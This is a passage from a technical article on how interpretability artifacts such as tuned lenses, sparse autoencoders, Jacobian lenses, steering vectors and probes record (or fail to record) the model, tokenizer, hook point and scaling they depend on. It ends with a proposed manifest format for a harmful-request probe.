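If an artifact's file recorded the exact model and setup, a program could catch most of these mismatches when loading it. Few published files record this much: they usually name the model and layer, and some give the model's commit, but none of the formats below includes a hash of the tokenizer or chat template. There seems to be no standard specifically for interpretability artifacts.

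### Tuned lenses

A tuned lens comes with a small configuration file that has fields for the model's name, its revision and a hash of its unembedding matrix. The hash is a fingerprint that changes if any number in the matrix changes. According to Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed*, it is meant to identify the model.

The first version of these files recorded much less. The file for GPT-2 Large had five entries, including the number of layers and the width, but not the model's name. In April 2023, levmckinney's *Lens Migration* converted 14 lenses to a new format. The new file for GPT-2 Large names the model and gives the full 40-character commit hash. However, it stores the unembedding hash under the misspelled key "unemebd_hash", so a program that looks for "unembed_hash" would not find it.

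The commit hashes also may not identify the model versions the lenses were trained on. The conversion script recorded the latest commit on the day it ran, but the lens for GPT-2 Large was at least six weeks old by then, judging by the dates in AlignmentResearch's *Commit History* (2023). To check each conversion, the script fed ten random vectors per layer into the old and new lenses and required nearly identical predictions. The old files contained their own copies of the unembedding matrix and final normalisation, while the new lenses take both from the current model. The test would therefore have detected a change in either, but not a change in the model's blocks. The recorded commits are probably still right, because developers rarely change the weights of an established model such as GPT-2.

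On 21 May 2023, levmckinney, in *Remove broken unembeding hashes*, edited the files of 28 lenses. Afterwards, no file had both a commit and an unembedding hash:

| Lenses | Models | Commit | Unembedding hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | GPT-2, GPT-NeoX, OPT and seven older Pythia models | yes | no |
| 6 | LLaMA, Vicuna and StableVicuna | no | yes |
| 8 | Seven newer Pythia models and one older one | no | no |

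The 14 lenses with a commit are the ones levmckinney converted in April, so their commits presumably came from the conversion script. The other 14 files have a null revision, so the user gets whatever the main branch currently contains.

EleutherAI retrained the Pythia models in 2023 and moved the originals to names ending in "v0", so a name such as "pythia-160m-deduped" referred to different weights before and after the change. The log of a lens training run for this model, Levmckinney's *pythia-160m-deduped* (2023), records the commit of the training code, but only a name for the model and a file name, "val.jsonl", for the data. It also records that the run started on 28 April 2023, so someone could look up which commit the model's main branch pointed to that day. This would identify the model unless the machine had used an older copy from its cache.

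If a lens has an unembedding hash that doesn't match the loaded model, the library logs a warning and loads the lens anyway. This is reasonable, because people sometimes use a lens on a different model on purpose, as Belrose and colleagues did when they applied a LLaMA lens to Vicuna. But the check can't run for the 22 lenses without a hash.

### What the unembedding hash misses

The lenses for LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B have the same unembedding hash, although Vicuna is a fine-tuned model. Perhaps fine-tuning left the matrix unchanged, or someone computed the hash from the wrong model. Either way, users can't distinguish these two lenses by the hash. The model names in the files are not much more helpful. The name is "vicuna-original-13b" in Vicuna's file and "vicuna-13b" in StableVicuna's, and neither includes the repository owner.

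Fine-tuning with LoRA can easily cause the same problem. LoRA adapters usually change matrices inside the blocks and leave the unembedding alone, so the hash still matches even though the lens may no longer fit the model.

The hash can also change when it shouldn't. Adding one token to the vocabulary adds a row to the matrix and changes the hash, even if every other row is the same. Storing the same matrix in a different number format can also change the hash.

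Hashing all the weight files would catch a LoRA adapter merged into the weights. However, file hashes also change if someone converts the files to another format or splits them differently. Hashing each matrix separately would be more robust, but people would first have to agree on the number format and the order of the values.

### Sparse autoencoders

SAELens keeps the settings a dictionary needs to run separate from its metadata, which describes the dictionary's origin. SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows how to read the model name, hook point and context size from the metadata. The dictionary runs without checking any of these, so the example on SAELens' home page can pass it random numbers in the right shape, 2,304 per token for Gemma 2 2B.

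Older SAELens files list far more settings. One configuration for GPT-2 Small, published by BayesianMonster, in *sae_lens_final / cfg.json*, has dozens of entries, down to the learning rate and random seed. These are the ones that matter most for reusing the dictionary:

| Setting | Recorded value | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "gpt2-small" | The revision |
| Hook point | "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" | Nothing |
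| Start token | Added | How documents within a block of text were separated |
| Scaling | A method, "expected_average_only_in" | The constant, and whether the weights already include it |
| Arguments for loading the model | None | The default values that applied |
| Software | SAELens 3.9.1 | The version of TransformerLens |

The empty list of loading arguments can mislead users. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the training program passes these arguments to TransformerLens' standard loading function, which rewrites the weights by default, as described earlier. The Usage Guide advises users to load models without this processing because most dictionaries were trained on raw activations. But if version 3.9.1 handled the arguments the same way, this GPT-2 dictionary was trained on processed activations, and following that advice would give it the wrong inputs. A file should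 therefore record the values actually used, even if they were the defaults.

Llama Scope's files are a better example of how to record scaling. The file for one dictionary at block 7 gives an average activation length of 5.90625. The dictionary needs inputs with an average length of 64, so a user can work out that the activations must be multiplied by 64 / 5.90625, or about 10.8.

The start-token setting also needs more detail than yes or no. SAELens can train on pretokenized text, and ctigges describes one such dataset, for Gemma 2B, in *openwebtext-gemma-1024-cl / sae_lens.json*. Each block of 1,024 tokens begins with a start token, and an end token separates the documents inside it, so a document in the middle of a block has no start token of its own. The file records all this but identifies the tokenizer only by name.

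Even accurate metadata can become hard to find when a library changes. Version 6 of SAELens reorganized the configuration, and the loading function now returns only the dictionary, not the configuration with it, according to SAELens' migration guide. The start-token setting moved into the metadata group, but some of the library's own example notebooks still read it from the old location until a fix in October 2025, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025). A standard would need a version number for the format itself so that programs can find each setting.

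Labels can also be wrong from the start. ArthurConmyGDM's *Update README.md* added a warning to the Gemma Scope README about small labelling issues and dictionaries that appear twice in the repository. Comparing file hashes would reveal exact duplicates, but finding a wrong layer label requires running the dictionary at several hook points, as described earlier.

Smaller projects often put this information only in prose, where a program can't reliably read it. The model card *SAE*, for a GPT-2 dictionary, lists "Layer: 6" without specifying whether the activations come from before or after the block. The card also has no machine-readable metadata, so Hugging Face shows a warning on the page.

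### Jacobian lenses

The Jacobian lens is a newer alternative to the tuned lens, published by Anthropic in July 2026. It doesn't train a map to imitate the model's predictions. It measures how a small change in a middle layer's activation $h_\ell$ affects the final activation and averages the result over many texts:

$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{final}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{unembed}(J_\ell h).$$

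If raising the first coordinate of $h_\ell$ by 0.1 raises the first coordinate of the final activation by 0.3 on average, the first entry of $J_\ell$ is 3. The matrix depends on every block between $h_\ell$ and the final activation, so, like a tuned lens, it is specific to one checkpoint.

Several people have since published such lenses, and their records vary. solarkyle's *jspace lenses* lists a "HF revision at fit time" for each of five models. Each entry is the first 12 characters of a commit hash, enough to find the commit in a repository's history. But the example code on the same page loads the model by name alone, so anyone who copies it gets the latest version. Adding the revision to that line would fix this.

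Another collection, *jspace-lenses*, stores a model name, the number of prompts and a creation date, among other metadata, inside the lens file, but lists no revision. The fitting script published with *jacobian lens* also loads the model and tokenizer by name. The card for *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* gives no commit either, but it specifies that the lens comes from the official 4-bit version of the model, which is not clear from the name "Inkling" alone.

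The files also need to record how each lens was computed. The Inkling lens maps activations to the model's last layer, while the lenses in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* map them to the second-to-last layer. Both choices are reasonable, but the matrices have the same shape, so a user can't tell from the shape which layer a lens maps to.

The creator of the Olmo lenses initially made four mistakes in such conventions. One was reading the activation entering a block instead of the one leaving it. Every wrong version gave plausible results, and only comparison with a published lens for a Qwen model revealed the mistakes. The lens from the neighbouring layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, a difference that could be mistaken for noise. The corrected code produced a lens with a similarity of 0.998.

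The Olmo collection covers 24 checkpoints of one model, so each file name has to include the revision it came from. The collection also shows that raw cosine similarity overstates how similar two lenses are. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of $J_\ell$ passes the activation through unchanged, which raises the cosine between any two lenses. The lens of an untrained model scored 0.509 against that of the trained one, but only 0.008 after subtracting the unchanged part.

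A shared file format doesn't guarantee comparable contents either. Festyve, in *jspace-lenses*, describes files compatible with the original format. A lens made with the same software for Pythia-70M had cosine similarities of 0.66 to 0.98 with an existing lens, depending on the layer. Sampling noise may explain some of the difference, but with a cosine as low as 0.66, a difference in method could too. For example, Festyve skipped the first 16 positions of each text, while the Olmo lenses skip four.

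### Steering vectors, adapters and probes

Steering vectors often have the least metadata. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, stores them as "control vectors" in its GGUF file format. Each file contains one direction per layer, the number of layers and a "model hint", usually the name of an architecture such as "llama". It has no standard field for a revision, and a vector for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B can have the same metadata as one for the chat version. The user sets the strength and the range of layers when starting the program, so someone who receives only the file doesn't know which values its creator tested.

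Adapter files are somewhat better. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, saves a configuration with fields for the base model's name and revision, but the revision is optional and often null. The "base_model" tag on a Hugging Face model card normally contains only a repository name, which helps trace a model's family but doesn't identify a checkpoint. In the forum post *How can I make my Hugging Face fine-tuned model's…*, one user asked how such a model's configuration could point to a specific commit of its parent.

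Probes have no common format, and people often save them as just weights and a bias. Some depend on more than one model file. The probes in *ProbeSAE* read the features of a fine-tuned dictionary instead of the model's raw activations. The original dictionaries are a separate download and are listed on the card by repository name. Reproducing such a probe's scores requires the same model, dictionary and probe.

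### Existing standards for software and models

Software developers have long faced a similar problem. A program may depend on hundreds of packages, and installing the latest version of each can break it. Package managers therefore write a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, even if the developer asked for "the latest version", and often a hash of its contents.

Artifact files could use the same principle with little extra work. In *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a user who read the code of Hugging Face's transformers library found that the library works out the current commit early in loading. A fitting script could save that commit even if the person running it asked only for "main". Scripts that publish artifacts are a good place to do this. For example, *Jacobian Lens Playground* provides a script that fits a lens, writes metadata for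 a catalogue and uploads the result. Its example command gives the model by name, but the script could look up the commit and record it.

Hugging Face already stores hashes for large files. The pages for the converted tuned lenses show the SHA-256 hash and exact size of each lens file. The hash identifies the lens but not the model it came from.

Two software standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, define a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a product's components. Both now have fields for machine-learning models and datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation supports a model-signing format that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Hashes and signatures also help detect tampering with shared artifacts.

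These standards could describe most of what an artifact depends on, but they have no agreed fields for a hook point, a token position or a scaling constant. CycloneDX allows custom entries, so an artifact's creator could add these fields, but other programs could use them only if people agreed on their names and meanings. Extending an existing format would probably be easier than creating a new standard, since tools for writing and signing the files already exist.

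### A minimal manifest for one probe

The manifest below draws on the practices and failures described so far and is not an existing standard. It describes an imaginary probe that detects harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The values are illustrative, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Example | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 | A program looks for a setting in the wrong place |
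| Probe file | SHA-256 3f9c… | Someone loads a duplicate, outdated or altered probe |
| Model | Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, commit 8e1d… | The owner replaces files under the same name |
| Weights | SHA-256 of each weight file; no adapter | A local copy or runtime adapter changes the model |
| Number format | bfloat16, not quantized | Rounding or overflow changes the activations |
| Tokenizer and template | SHA-256 of each; no extra start token; at most 2,048 tokens | The model receives different tokens |
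| Position | Last token, after the template opens the assistant's turn | The probe reads the wrong token |
| Hook point | Residual stream leaving block 14, counting from zero | The probe reads another vector of the same width |
| Software | Library names and versions; no rewriting of weights | The loader changes the activations |
| Scaling | Means and standard deviations stored with the probe; apply once | The program scales the input twice or not at all |
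| Threshold | 1.4, for 1% false alarms on 5,000 named harmless prompts | Someone uses the threshold for very different traffic |
| Purpose | Harmful requests; training dataset and its commit | Someone uses the probe for a property it wasn't trained on |
| Reference cases | Ten prompts with token IDs, activations and scores | An error that the other fields miss |

The reference cases matter most because they test the program's behavior rather than relying on the recorded settings. When the probe loads, the program runs the ten prompts and compares the token IDs, activations and scores with the reference values, in that order. If the token IDs differ, the tokenizer, template or start token is wrong. If the IDs match but the activations differ, the likely causes are the weights, hook point, number format or loading options. If the activations match but the scores differ, the problem is in the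 scaling or the probe itself.

The probe's creator should save the activations as well as the scores, because different activations can produce the same score. In the earlier example, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(4, 6.5)$ both scored 1.

Requiring activations to match exactly is too strict, since the batch size alone can change the rounding. The creator could run the reference prompts with several batch sizes and on different hardware, then set the tolerance slightly above the largest difference. If the tolerance is too loose, the check could accept an activation from a neighbouring layer, which may be quite similar.

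Other artifacts would need a few different fields. A dictionary's manifest should include its activation function, its thresholds, and its expected L0 and reconstruction error, with a note on whether those two measurements include the start token. A lens's manifest should include its target layer and the source of its unembedding matrix. A steering vector's manifest should include the strength it was tested at, the typical norm of the activations it was tested on, and the token positions it is applied to.

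### Costs and limits

Recording hashes and reference activations takes little computer time or storage. A program that hashes 500 megabytes per second needs about 30 seconds for a 15-gigabyte model, and it can often reuse the hashes that Hugging Face stores. Ten reference activations from Qwen2.5-7B, each with 3,584 dimensions, take about 72 kilobytes in a 16-bit format.

Getting people to record the information is harder. They tend to leave fields empty in long forms, as the null revisions in the tuned-lens files show, so the software should fill in as much as possible when it fits the artifact. A commit added later is only a guess at which version was used. Some details also can't be published. Reference prompts for a safety monitor might help attackers. Users of a model available only through an online service can't hash its weights, so the provider would have to keep the manifest and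 run the test itself.

Programs also need rules for handling a mismatch. If the commit differs but the weight, tokenizer and template hashes match, the probe can run as before. If the hook point is wrong, the program should refuse to load the probe. If the weights differ, the program should warn the user and require a new test on labelled prompts. Refusing to load whenever the weights differ would prevent many successful transfers, such as using the base Mistral dictionary on the chat model.

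A probe can match a model perfectly and still be invalid. Devbunova's original probe responded to the layout of prompts. It would have passed every check on its source model, because the fault was in its training data.
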